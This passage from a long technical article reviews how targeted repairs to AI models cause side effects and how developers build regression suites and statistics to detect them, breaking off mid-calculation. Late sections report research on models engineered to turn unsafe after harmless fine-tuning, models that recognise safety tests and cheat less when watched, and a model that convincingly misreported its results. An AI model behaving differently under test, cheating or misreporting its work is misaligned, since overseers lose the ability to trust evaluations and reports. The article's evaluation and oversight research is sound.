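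The unedited model answered 59.2% of these questions correctly. It answered 47.1% after gentle LoRA training on the 1,000 facts and 45.4% after MEMIT. The LoRA model's MMLU score stayed at 62.75%, but its perplexity roughly tripled, from 9.8 to 29.0. Random changes of matched size did only about a twentieth as much damage to how well the model's confidence tracked its accuracy, so the edits did more than add noise. Every question in the document test came with conflicting evidence, which makes the test much harsher than ordinary searching.

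Anand also found the opposite problem, where a model passes the editing checks but is badly damaged. Three of the five combinations of model and method fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits, including AlphaEdit on Qwen and MEMIT on Mistral. Throughout, the models gave the new answer every time, and locality looked normal. Anand had reduced the sample of ordinary text that MEMIT and AlphaEdit use to protect existing knowledge, which may have made them less stable than usual.

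AlphaEdit also had trouble with Qwen in another experiment. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) tested it on the same model, whose average score on five general tasks fell from 54.8 to 17.5 after 3,000 edits with one set of facts and to 28.8 with another.

### How newer methods limit the damage

Ordinary fine-tuning keeps pushing the probability of the new answer towards 100%, without controlling how the rest is divided among the alternatives. KLOD stops pushing at 85% and penalises changes in the alternatives' relative probabilities. Suppose a model gives "Rome" 60%, "Milan" 30% and "Paris" 10%, and the edit should make it answer "Paris". With "Paris" at 85%, this penalty is lowest if the remaining 15% is still divided two to one, with 10% for "Rome" and 5% for "Milan". KLOD also penalises changes to the model's predictions for the words of the question.

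The table compares KLOD with LocFT-BF, a similar method without these constraints, after 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B using facts from the CounterFact dataset.

| Measure | LocFT-BF | KLOD |
|---|---|---|
| New answer given | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| New answer given to reworded question | 55.8% | 47.4% |
| Unrelated predictions unchanged | 1.9% | 44.8% |
| Average on general tasks (62.1 before editing) | 41.9 | 60.8 |

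With KLOD, the model kept nearly all of its general ability, but more than half of its predictions on the unrelated prompts still changed. With facts from another dataset, ZsRE, 86.5% of these predictions stayed the same. Jeong and colleagues say the method reduces the damage but does not eliminate it, and results on the reworded questions show that some of the protection weakens the repair.

Another approach, used in *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), stores the edits in copies of one feed-forward matrix and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each prompt, the system measures how differently a copy would respond from the original and uses the copy only if the difference exceeds a threshold. It also tracks the copies' mistakes, deletes the copies that make the most and retrains on the failed examples.

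After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, this method preserved 89% of unrelated answers, compared with 62% for a version of MEMIT and 1% for ROME, but the model gave the new answer only 68% of the time. GRACE, an older method that also stores edits separately, preserved 100% of unrelated answers and gave the new answer 93% of the time. It achieved this by rarely applying an edit to a reworded question, where its success rate was 8%. Like the special case for 17, a GRACE edit fixes little beyond the original input, but GRACE would still get a perfect score on a test that measured only side effects.

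Even a separate store does not prevent all damage. Wang and colleagues report that MMLU accuracy fell from 65.9% to 63.3% after only 100 edits. They call this a slight change, which is fair for an exam score, but the score does not measure behaviour on the prompts most like the edited ones.

With the newest methods, a model can take many more edits before it collapses. *HiEdit* kept a model close to its original level on most general tasks after 10,000 edits, and the method in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* avoided collapse through all 20,877 edits, with a noticeable decline on one task. *BetaEdit* (2026) limits the total drift in the weights, and reports that other editing methods also kept working through 10,000 edits when its protection for past edits was added to them. These papers measure damage mainly with general benchmarks, so their results show that a model can keep its general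 abilities after many edits, but not that each edit leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged.

### Behaviour edits with small reported side effects

Some researchers report that changing a model's behaviour has almost no side effects. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, used fact-editing methods to change how models act in moral situations. In one scenario, a student describing a group project can either share the credit or exaggerate their own part, and an edit makes the model choose one or the other.

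When Llama 3 8B was tested on four general benchmarks before and after such edits, the largest change, averaged over five edits, was a fall from 62.2% to 61.0% on a set of yes-or-no questions. Scores on factual questions, mathematics and logical inference changed even less. The mathematics score was 99.6% before editing, which is so high for a model of this size that the questions or the marking were probably too easy to reveal much.

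These numbers are believable and agree with the other evidence, since a single repair in OLMo-7B and CAST on Llama also barely changed general scores. But Huang and colleagues did not include benign neighbours in this test. Their four benchmarks cover facts, arithmetic and logic, while an edit to moral behaviour is most likely to affect other moral behaviour.

The same paper contains that test, under a different heading. The researchers made one edit to one scenario and found that the model's moral judgement shifted substantially across many others. They present this as a finding about how powerful such edits are, for good or ill. For a targeted repair, it is a large side effect. A developer might welcome an edit that makes a model more honest everywhere, but could not call it local. The same spread would be alarming if the edit taught the model something slightly wrong.

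General benchmarks sometimes detect the damage. For example, mathematics scores fell when Yan and colleagues disabled neurons associated with refusing. A drop on a general benchmark is good evidence that a repair did harm, but an unchanged score is weak evidence that it did none.

### Break rates in image classifiers

Side effects are easier to measure in image classifiers than in chat models, because every test image has one correct label. RepTran's 1.5% average is a *break rate*, the share of previously correct answers that a repair makes wrong. If the test images resemble those the classifier will process in use, the break rate is a fair estimate of the damage users will see. No current test of a chat model provides such an estimate.

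Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce the break rate with *NeuRecover*, which uses the classifier's training history. A network sometimes gets an image right after one pass over the training data and wrong after the next. NeuRecover compares the last two saved versions of the network and finds the images that only the earlier version got right (*regressed*) and those that only the later version got right (*improved*).

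It then selects weights that changed a lot between the two versions, strongly affect the regressed images, and do not strongly affect the improved ones. The reasoning is that a mistake should be fairly easy to undo if the network recently got the image right, and that leaving the other weights alone protects what the network has since learned. A trial-and-error search finds new values for the selected weights, with a reward for keeping correct answers correct. The search checks the correct answers with the largest errors, since those are the easiest to break.

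The researchers compared NeuRecover with Arachne and with retraining on extra data. In one experiment, they tried to stop a classifier from mistaking cats for dogs. The table converts the paper's percentages for one network into approximate numbers of images, out of a test set of 10,000.

| Method | Misclassified cats fixed, of 339 | Correct answers broken, of 8,088 | Net change in correct answers |
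|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 16 | 40 | +33 |
| Arachne | 113 | 301 | −100 |
| Retraining | 59 | 400 | +123 |

Retraining gave the best overall accuracy but broke 400 previously correct answers. To reach that accuracy, it must have fixed about 520 others. The researchers call this shuffling, and it is a problem for anyone who has to investigate each new failure. Ordinary updates to language models have a similar effect. NeuRecover broke a tenth as many answers as retraining but fixed only 16 of the cats.

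In tests on a specific type of mistake across six networks, NeuRecover broke 0.2% to 2.0% of correct answers, compared with 2.3% to 12.7% for retraining and 0.7% to 23.7% for Arachne. It also fixed only 2% to 12% of the mistakes it targeted, so its low break rate may partly reflect how little it changed.

NeuRecover's advantage shrinks when the goal is to fix mistakes of any kind. In that setting, retraining repaired more images than NeuRecover on all nine networks compared, and broke fewer on three. The researchers suggest this is because retraining can then fix whichever mistakes are easiest.

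Nobody has shown that the method works on a language model, but its central idea could apply to one. The developers of the abusive chat model could run their put-down requests on earlier saved versions and look for prompts that one version declined and a later one answered with abuse. If they found some, the weights that changed between those versions would be plausible causes. If no version ever declined those prompts, there would be no earlier refusal behaviour to recover.

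### The same repairs under different tests

The table sets the main results side by side. Where a study used more than one kind of test, each has its own row.

| Study | Repair | Test | Damage found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canesse and colleagues | CAST steering, Llama 8B | MMLU | 0.07 points lost |
| Canesse and colleagues | CAST steering, Llama 8B | Benign neighbours | Share not refused fell from 97.1% to 70.8% |
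| Hakimi and colleagues | One suppressed passage, OLMo-7B | General tasks | Less than 0.4 points of change |
| Hakimi and colleagues | One suppressed passage, OLMo-7B | Other contexts needing the same words | 19.3% of correct predictions broken |
| Hakimi and colleagues | 100 suppressed passages, OLMo-7B | General tasks | Up to 15.3 points lost on average |
| Anand | 1,000 facts, gentle LoRA, Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | None |
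| Anand | 1,000 facts, gentle LoRA, Qwen2.5-7B | Questions with conflicting documents | Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | MEMIT or AlphaEdit, one edit after another, Llama 3 8B | Edit success and general language ability | Sharp decline after about 2,000 edits |
| Jeong and colleagues | 3,000 CounterFact facts, KLOD, Llama 3 8B | General tasks | Average fell from 62.1 to 60.8 |
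| Jeong and colleagues | 3,000 CounterFact facts, KLOD, Llama 3 8B | Unrelated prompts | 55% of predictions changed |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 edits in a separate store | MMLU | Accuracy fell from 65.9% to 63.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | One moral behaviour, Llama 3 8B | Four general benchmarks | At most 1.2 points lost |
| Huang and colleagues | One moral behaviour, several models | Other moral scenarios | Substantial shift in judgements |
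| Tokui and colleagues | One type of mistake, six image classifiers | Images previously classified correctly | 0.2% to 2.0% broken |

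## Building a regression suite that can detect the damage

Rerunning a regression suite detects damage only if the suite contains tests that the damage can affect. Developers who ran only MMLU would have approved the CAST repair to Llama 8B despite its needless refusals, and they would miss the same kind of damage after every later change.

### What goes into the suite

The developers of the abusive chat model need at least six kinds of test. Some should be *held out*, meaning nobody used them while making the repair.

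| Part of the suite | Example | Failure it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Target prompts | The 20 requests that produced abuse | The repair doesn't work or has worn off |
| Held-out harmful variants | A put-down request in French | The repair works only on the original wording |
| Benign neighbours | The farewell speech | The model refuses harmless requests |
| Earlier fixed failures | Prompts that once made the model reveal private data | The new repair has undone an old one |
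| General ability | MMLU, mathematics and coding problems | The model has lost knowledge or skill |
| Long or tool-using tasks | Search a folder of emails and draft a complaint from them | The model makes bad decisions partway through a task |

Developers can easily forget to retest failures they fixed earlier. Those repairs can wear off when the model is later trained on something else, as factual edits did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and a new repair may change weights that an old one depends on. Each time developers fix a failure, they should permanently add its prompts, variants and neighbours to the suite.

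The suite should include long tasks because a single reply may not reveal the damage. Anand's edited Qwen model kept its MMLU score but became worse at choosing between conflicting documents. A repaired chat model might write a farewell speech without trouble but stop partway through writing a complaint to a manager when it opens an email that quotes an insult. For such tasks, the grader should check the model's actions, such as which files it changed and what it sent, as well as what it wrote.

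*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* describes an attempt to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to write Perl, a programming language. The researchers tested the model by running its programs, and in one training run the share of problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six steps. They also tracked the probability that the model gave to correct programs, which takes less compute to measure. When this probability had fallen to a set threshold, the model had lost 8% to 15% of its original pass rate under one removal method and 76% to 93% under another, so the probability was a poor substitute for running the programs.

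The researchers set a separate limit for each neighbouring skill. The drop in pass rate had to stay below 10 percentage points in each of two other languages, Python and Bash, and perplexity on general text could rise by about 5% at most. A limit on the average drop would have been a weaker check, because an 18-point drop in Bash with no change in Python averages to 9 points and would pass.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, give similar advice to companies that build products on another firm's model. They recommend grouping prompts by the risk they represent and setting a pass mark for each group. In a small trial, they ran 25 coding prompts on seven Claude models, three to five times each. Database and login code stayed stable across models, but tasks that required a strict data format were more likely to fail in new ways, which an overall score could have hidden.

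*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) matches types of test to six risks in medical and other regulated software. The risks include leaks of private data, advice outside the product's purpose, and bias between groups of people. The chat model's developers should test for bias too, because a repair could teach the model to protect colleagues with some names but not others.

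### Patches that pass their own tests

The developers will use some of their prompts to make the repair, for example as training examples or to choose the strength of a steering vector. Success on those prompts is weak evidence that the repair works on others. Research on automatic repair of ordinary programs shows how misleading such success can be.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used 998 faulty versions of six small programs, collected from students in a first programming course. Each program had two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor from the assignment and the other mostly generated by a tool from a correct solution. The researchers gave two repair tools only the instructor's tests. These repair tools use fault localization to choose where to change the program, then delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the program until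 every test passes.

Each patch therefore passed all the tests its tool had used to make it. But the median patch from each tool passed only 75% of the other set. That set contained six to ten tests per program, so a typical patch failed about two. The patches *overfitted*, meaning they suited the particular tests instead of the task, as the special case for 17 did.

Overfitting was worse when the tools had fewer tests. It was also a particular danger for programs that already passed most of their tests, where the tools were at least as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. The chat model is in a similar position, since it passes 80 of its 100 prompts. The programs were tiny and the tools were old, so the percentages don't carry over to neural networks, but the reason for holding out tests still applies.

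More tests can help, but their source matters. Smith and colleagues got better patches by guiding the tools with the instructor's tests than with the generated ones. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) added generated tests to the repair of 224 real Java bugs. The new tests could change the patch, but they were not effective at turning a wrong patch into a correct one. A generated test also needs a correct expected answer. A language model can write hundreds of variants and neighbours for the chat model in minutes, but someone still has to check that each one is correctly labelled as harmful or benign.

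The students' own corrections also overfitted, even though the students never saw the instructor's tests. They could submit a program as often as they liked, and learned only how many tests it passed each time. Hiding the held-out prompts from the people making the repair may therefore not be enough if they rerun the prompts after every adjustment and keep the version that scores best. The developers could divide the held-out prompts into two sets, using one to compare candidate repairs and the other only to test the final candidate.

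Closely related prompts should stay together when the prompts are split into training and held-out sets. If five paraphrases of a request go into training and five into the held-out set, the second five will be almost as easy as the first. It is safer to hold out every paraphrase of a request, a whole language or everything one person wrote. Li and colleagues' neuron selections, for example, looked stable until the researchers added prompts from a different source.

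### Metamorphic tests

All these tests need a grader to judge each reply. A *metamorphic test* reduces this work by comparing two results. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect, then checks for that effect. For instance, if the model helps with the request for a farewell speech, it should not refuse when a typo is added. The tester can check this without deciding what makes a good speech.

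*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) uses metamorphic tests to compare successive versions of text classifiers. In the paper's example, a spam filter recognises "Win a free iPhone now" but, after an update, misses the same message with "smartphone" in place of "iPhone". The tool has ten rules for altering a text. Some alterations, such as changing the capitals, should leave the classifier's answer unchanged, while others, such as adding a negation to a film review, should reverse it.

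The tool generates the altered texts once and stores them, so every version gets the same tests. For the original texts that both versions classify correctly, it measures how often each version responds as expected to the altered copies. Suppose both versions classify the same 1,000 reviews correctly, but when the reviews contain added typing errors, the old version gets 950 right and the new one gets 800. The pass rate has fallen by 15 percentage points, which the tool flags as a regression if it exceeds the limit. Users decide beforehand which rules are important enough to block a release.

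In a pilot, the researchers followed a classifier from the BERT family, an older type of transformer, through three updates. They retrained it, then replaced it with a smaller model trained to imitate it, then stored the smaller model's weights less precisely. The tool produced 27 reports and flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. All 16 involved extra spaces, changed capitals or typing errors. In one case, retraining raised accuracy on a test of logical inference from 46% to 73% but lowered the pass rate on texts with extra spaces from 69% to 45%, a regression that developers would have missed if they had looked only at accuracy.

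The pilot shows that metamorphic tests can reveal regressions that don't appear in accuracy scores. It doesn't show what share of regressions they detect, because nobody had a full list. The updates also changed whole models, so the results provide little evidence about how often a targeted repair would cause such problems. The tool uses only original inputs that both versions get right, so it leaves out *negative flips*, which the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. Developers have to count these with ordinary tests.

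For the chat model, the developers could change the colleague's name, add a spelling mistake or put the request at the end of a longer message, then check whether the model's decision to help or decline stays the same. They also need changes that should reverse the decision, because a model that refuses everything would pass every test in which the decision should stay the same. For example, changing "put-down" to "compliment" should turn a refusal into help.

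### Damaging the model to test the suite

If a suite finds no damage, either the repair did none or the suite can't detect it. Programmers distinguish these cases with *mutation testing*, which runs the suite on many mutants and counts those that it detects, or *kills*. The basic measure is

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ mutants that a test could kill

The score leaves out mutants that behave exactly like the original, because no test could distinguish them from it.

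The developers of the chat model could deliberately damage copies of the repaired version. They might halve the output of some refusal heads, add a weak refusal vector to every prompt, or fine-tune briefly on a few rude replies. Suppose they make 40 of these mutants and find that ten behave like the undamaged repaired model even on a very large collection of prompts. If the suite detects 21 of the remaining 30, its mutation score is 0.70. The nine mutants it missed are more useful than the score. If eight of them refuse too many harmless requests, the suite needs more benign neighbours.

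In an ordinary program, one changed test result is enough to kill a mutant. A neural network's results also vary by chance, because training is random and many mutations alter randomly chosen weights. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MUFF*, used the existing tool DeepMutation++ to apply the same mutation twice to one digit classifier. The two mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points, so whether a test set kills such a mutant depends largely on which copy the tester makes.

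DeepCrime, another earlier tool, deals with this by comparing groups of networks. It changes the training program or data, for example by deleting part of the data, and trains 20 networks with that change. Together these count as one mutant. It then compares their accuracies on the test set with those of several networks trained without the change. The test set kills the mutant only if the difference meets two conditions:

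- it is statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation
- its *effect size*, which measures how large it is, reaches a set minimum

The second condition is necessary because even a trivial difference becomes significant if the tester trains enough networks.

Most of DeepCrime's mutations come in different strengths, and its mutation score is the share of detectable strengths that the test set detects. It treats a strength as detectable if the network's own training data reveal it, since a network's behaviour on its training data should be the most sensitive to a change in training. Kim and colleagues give the example of adding noise to some of the training data. If the training data reveal the change once 30% or more of them are noisy, and the test set reveals it only from 50%, the score is

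(100 − 50) ÷ (100 − 30) = 0.71

The developers of a chat model can't rerun everything it learned from, so they would need a substitute, such as a large pool of carefully graded prompts.

A high mutation score means little if the mutants are so badly damaged that any suite would detect them. Kim and colleagues check for this by also scoring a deliberately weak test set, which contains only inputs that the network handles with confidence. They define

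sensitivity = (score of full set − score of weak set) ÷ score of full set

If the full set scores 0.8 and the weak set scores 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.75. If both score 0.8, the sensitivity is zero, and the mutants are no use for telling a good test set from a poor one.

The tool MuFF makes subtle mutants of a trained network by shrinking its weights. It searches for an amount of shrinkage that is detectable but not obvious, and keeps making mutants until their average accuracy settles. On four networks, its mutants were on average 60 percentage points more sensitive than DeepMutation++'s and 25 points more sensitive than DeepCrime's. It also made mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime. The chat model's developers could do something similar by shrinking the output of the refusal heads by 5%, then 10%, and so on, to find the mildest damage their suite detects.

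### How closely mutants resemble real faults

A suite that detects artificial damage may still miss the damage that real repairs cause. Similarly, Pearson and colleagues found that fault localization methods that did well on planted bugs did not do well on real ones.

Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, measure realism by comparing a mutant with a network that has a real fault. They train several copies of the original network and of the mutant, and run them all on the same tests. For each test, they calculate how often the original passes and the mutant fails. They do the same for the faulty network, then calculate

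realism = sum of the smaller value for each test ÷ sum of the larger value for each test

Suppose the values for three tests are 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for the mutant, and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 for the real fault. The smaller value from each test adds up to 0.8 and the larger to 1.7, so the realism is 0.8/1.7, or about 0.47. It would be 1 if the mutant failed each test exactly as often as the faulty network.

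The researchers also measured how hard each mutant was to detect, and selected the types and strengths of mutation that scored well on both realism and difficulty. On real faults held out from the selection, this reduced the number of mutants by up to 55.6% while preserving typical levels of realism and difficulty. This matters because retraining is slow. DeepCrime took more than 123 hours to generate and analyse mutants of a single small digit classifier.

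Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, tried to make realistic mutants without retraining. They collected 25,252 pairs of networks, each an original and a mutant retrained with one of DeepCrime's changes. They used these pairs to train another network to predict how a given training mistake would change a model's weights. On 12 real faults, the resulting mutants behaved significantly more like the faulty networks than DeepMutation++'s mutants did.

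However, they were not significantly more realistic than DeepCrime's mutants or random weight changes of the same size. The comparison with random changes weakens the case for the method, because the size of the change may explain much of its success. But the study used only 12 faults, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage.

These results all come from small classifiers, and none of the studies applies mutation testing to a language model's safety suite. Chishti and colleagues mention mutation testing among the methods that give ordinary software tests a clear standard of coverage, and they call the equivalent for language models an open question.

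Computing time shouldn't prevent the chat model's developers from trying it. Running 30 mutants on 1,000 prompts, with five replies to each, would take 150,000 replies. Finding realistic mutants would be harder, but the developers probably have some already. Any earlier repair that they rejected because it broke something is a real example of the damage their suite should detect. They would need to keep those versions and rerun the suite on them whenever they change the suite.

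### Different formats and exported weights

A suite can miss a failure if it asks for the same thing in only one way. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* describes two versions of Qwen3-8B trained to refuse certain geography questions. Both refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" The researchers then had a much smaller model suggest answers, and asked the refusing models whether each suggestion was correct, yes or no. They chose the suggestion for which "yes" was most probable relative to "no". When the true answer was among the suggestions, the refusing models identified it 90.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.2% for the original Qwen3-8B.

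The models had evidently learned to withhold the answers without losing the ability to recognise them. But the new format did not make them a useful source of answers. Over all 159 questions, the procedure found the right answer 83.7% of the time, compared with 85.2% for taking the smaller model's most frequent suggestion.

Similarly, the abusive chat model might decline to write a put-down but still complete one that the user has started, or pick the cruellest from a list. The suite should therefore include prompts that request the same harmful content as a free reply, a choice between options, a continuation and a step in a longer task. The benign neighbours should come in the same formats, since a repair could make the model refuse any request to complete a sentence about a colleague.

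The developers must also test the version of the model that users will get. Training usually stores each weight in 32 bits, but developers often release models in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps fewer digits. The next number after 1 that bf16 can store is about 1.0078. If a repair raises a weight from 1 to 1.003, exporting the model rounds it back to 1 and erases the change, while a weight raised to 1.005 is rounded up to 1.0078. In general, a change can vanish if it is smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight.

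This can make a gentle repair look more effective in training than it is in use. With two methods of removing Perl, the drop in the probability of correct programs was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the exported models than in the trained versions. Some of that difference may come from running the exported models with less precise arithmetic. The share of weight changes erased doesn't reliably predict the effect on behaviour. In another experiment, exporting erased 37% to 41% of the changes, but the number of harmful requests that the models fulfilled, out of 200, shifted by no more than eight. Developers can measure the effect only by running the suite on the exported model, with the same software that will serve it to users.

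### Updates after the test

A suite's results apply to the version the developers tested. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues prove that no test that examines only a model's inputs and outputs (a *black-box* test) can guarantee that the model will remain safe after further training.

The proof uses the fact that different weights can produce identical outputs. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, which could be 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. Either way, the output equals the input, so no black-box test can distinguish the two networks. But training changes each weight by an amount that depends on the other. Suppose one training step adds 0.01 times the other weight to each. The first network's weights become 1.01 and 1.01, so it multiplies its input by about 1.02. The second's become 10.001 and 0.2, so it multiplies its input by about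 2.

Bakman and colleagues prove that a large network has enough weights for someone to set them so that a single training step on harmless data makes the network give a particular forbidden answer. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers someone can hide in a network this way can grow in proportion to its spare weights.

They then built language models with this property by training them to refuse harmful requests but comply after one more training step on unrelated, harmless data. The models passed standard safety tests before that step and became unsafe after it. Because the researchers made the models fragile on purpose, the experiment shows that such models can exist but doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces them. Better evidence about ordinary models comes from Guo and colleagues, who found that 100 harmless examples can undo much of a model's refusal behaviour.

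The proof is less of a problem for developers who control every update, because they can rerun the suite after each one. It matters more for a company that publishes its weights or lets customers fine-tune the model. Before release, that company could fine-tune several copies on harmless data similar to what its customers are likely to use, and run the suite on each. This could reveal that a repair is fragile, but couldn't rule out failure after some other update.

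### Models that recognise a test

The suite is also less informative if the model behaves differently in tests than with real users. According to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Neo Research found that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect evaluations.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) measured how much this can change a model's behaviour. Given a task with an opportunity to cheat, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These findings come from a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

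On other tasks in the author's benchmark, Fable 5.2 misreported numbers in its solutions. Its reports were so convincing that the author at first suspected the graders were wrongly flagging honest work. This is another reason for graders of long tasks to check the model's work directly instead of relying on its report.

Models don't always do better when they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared safety tests of agents with similar decisions in real use. The tests gave agents long tasks with warnings, restrictions or obstacles along the way. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions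 shifted them in opposite directions.

The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. A model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than its suspicion that it is being tested. This could explain why the added line affected Fable 5.2, since the line mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour.

If the chat model recognises that a prompt is a test for abuse, it may decline more readily than it would with a real user, which would make the repair look better than it is. The developers could make the suite harder to recognise by basing prompts on real conversations and varying their format. They could also rerun the suite with an added line telling the model that the prompts are a test for abuse. If the results change a lot, the suite's scores may not reliably predict how the model will behave in use. If they don't, the model may have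 recognised the test even without the added line, so the developers should also compare the suite's results with failures that users report.

When a model writes out its reasoning, developers can search that reasoning for remarks about being tested. This check may be getting weaker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. If a model's reasoning never mentions a test, developers can't safely conclude that the model didn't recognise one.

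## Telling a regression from noise and deciding on release

After almost any repair, some tests will change from pass to fail even if the repair did no harm, because a model's replies vary from run to run and graders make mistakes. Before releasing a repaired model, its developers need to know how many of these failures reflect real damage and decide how much damage they are willing to accept.

### Negative flips behind a better average

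A change in the overall score shows only the difference between the number of cases that got better and the number that got worse. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) reports an ordinary update that retrained an image classifier to recognise additional classes. The error rate on images from the original classes fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of these images were negative flips, meaning that the old model classified them correctly and the updated model did not. For every 10,000 of these images, the update corrected about 937 errors and introduced 614 new ones.

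Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the *negative flip rate* as

cases the old model passes and the new model fails ÷ cases the old model passes

RepTran and NeuRecover both calculate the break rate as a share of the old model's correct answers. Judging by their figures, Ricci and colleagues appear to divide by all cases instead. Dividing by the old model's correct answers would raise their rate from 6.1% to 8.2%. The gap between the two measures is larger when the old model did badly. If it passed only 20 of 100 prompts and a repair breaks ten of those, the break rate is 50% of the prompts it passed but 10% of all prompts.

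### Changes that a single run misses

Counting flips treats every prompt as either passing or failing. But each prompt has some probability of passing, which can change a lot without causing a flip. For example, a request for a put-down might get abusive replies 5% of the time before an update and 30% of the time after it, while the reply at temperature zero stays polite.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, measured such changes by running 2,000 difficult multiple-choice questions ten times each on two pairs of models. The method comes from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the imprecision of the questionnaire would explain. For each question, it calculates

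(new share of correct answers − old share) ÷ standard error of the difference

The change counts as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For the Llama models, the standard error was 0.085, so a change of two correct answers in ten was enough.

| Update | Overall accuracy | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% to 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
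| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B | 44.9% to 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% |

Answers to 21% of the questions changed reliably in the Llama update and 28% in the Qwen update, although overall accuracy rose by less than three points in each. These were updates to whole models, so the figures don't show how many answers a targeted repair would change.

The totals are probably too high, because Cacioli used one standard error for all the questions in each pair. Scores vary much more between runs on a question that a model gets right half the time than on one it always gets right. If two versions both have a 50% chance on a question, their scores out of ten will differ by at least two about half the time, and the method will wrongly count the question as changed. Cacioli's breakdown of the Llama results also adds up to 591 changed questions, but the figure of 21% is based on 426.

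Still, many of the changes were too large to put down to chance. Among the questions counted as changed, the median shift was five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen.

Cacioli also compared the results with those from randomly swapping the version labels. The 254 questions on which Qwen did reliably worse were within the range this produced, which went up to 299. However, swapping two whole sets of answers reverses a change without making it smaller, so the comparison is better for judging whether improvements outnumber deteriorations than for judging how many of the changes are real.

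Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, economics and psychology, while Qwen3 got worse at law and better at the other three. The questions that changed in one model family had almost no relation to those that changed in the other. Developers therefore can't rely on a list of fragile prompts from someone else's model, and they should check each subject separately.

For the Llama pair, Cacioli checked how well a single run at temperature zero would have detected changes. It missed 179 of the 425 reliably changed questions in this comparison, or 42%. Of the 329 questions it flagged as changed, 83 had not changed reliably.

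Cacioli's general measure of reliability reached 0.90 with just three samples per question. But that measure reflects how well the scores distinguish easy questions from hard ones, whereas a safety suite has to detect rare failures. If a prompt draws abuse in 10% of replies, three replies will all be free of abuse 73% of the time. The developers of the abusive chat model should therefore sample the put-down requests many more times than the mathematics problems.

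### Testing whether the loss is real

Suppose these developers run the old and repaired models on 1,000 benign neighbours, each based on a different request. Thirty prompts change from pass to fail and 14 from fail to pass, so the pass rate falls by 1.6 percentage points.

*McNemar's test* calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if a flip were equally likely in either direction. It ignores the 956 prompts whose results stayed the same:

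(negative flips − positive flips)² ÷ (negative flips + positive flips) = (30 − 14)² ÷ 44 = 5.8

A value this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02), which is fairly good evidence that the repair did some net harm. But the test measures only the balance between negative and positive flips. With 30 flips in each direction, the value would be zero even if the repair had broken 30 important prompts and fixed 30 unimportant ones. Developers should therefore read the negative flips whatever the test result.

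### Ruling out rare failures

For the worst failures, the release decision depends on how often the repaired model still produces them, regardless of how often the old model did. Passing every test doesn't establish that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.3%, 1,000 independent tests would produce no failures about 5% of the time, because 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. So after 1,000 clean tests, the developers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%.

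If no test fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the developers need about 4,700 tests in total to support the same limit.

This calculation applies only to the kinds of request that the tests represent. If all 3,000 put-down requests are in English, the result gives no such assurance about requests in French.

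### Setting a limit on acceptable loss

In a small suite, finding no significant loss can be misleading. If 100 benign neighbours produce five negative flips and two positive ones, McNemar's statistic is only 1.3, which is well within chance. But the pass rate has fallen by three points, and the data are compatible with a true loss of about eight points. If developers treat "no significant difference" as a pass, they are more likely to approve a repair when they test it on fewer cases.

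A *non-inferiority test* avoids this problem. The developers choose a *margin*, the largest loss they would accept, and approve the repair only if the data rule out a larger loss. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for the loss and check that its upper end is below the margin.

For the 1,000 neighbours, the standard error of the loss is

√(44 − 16² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0066, or 0.66 points

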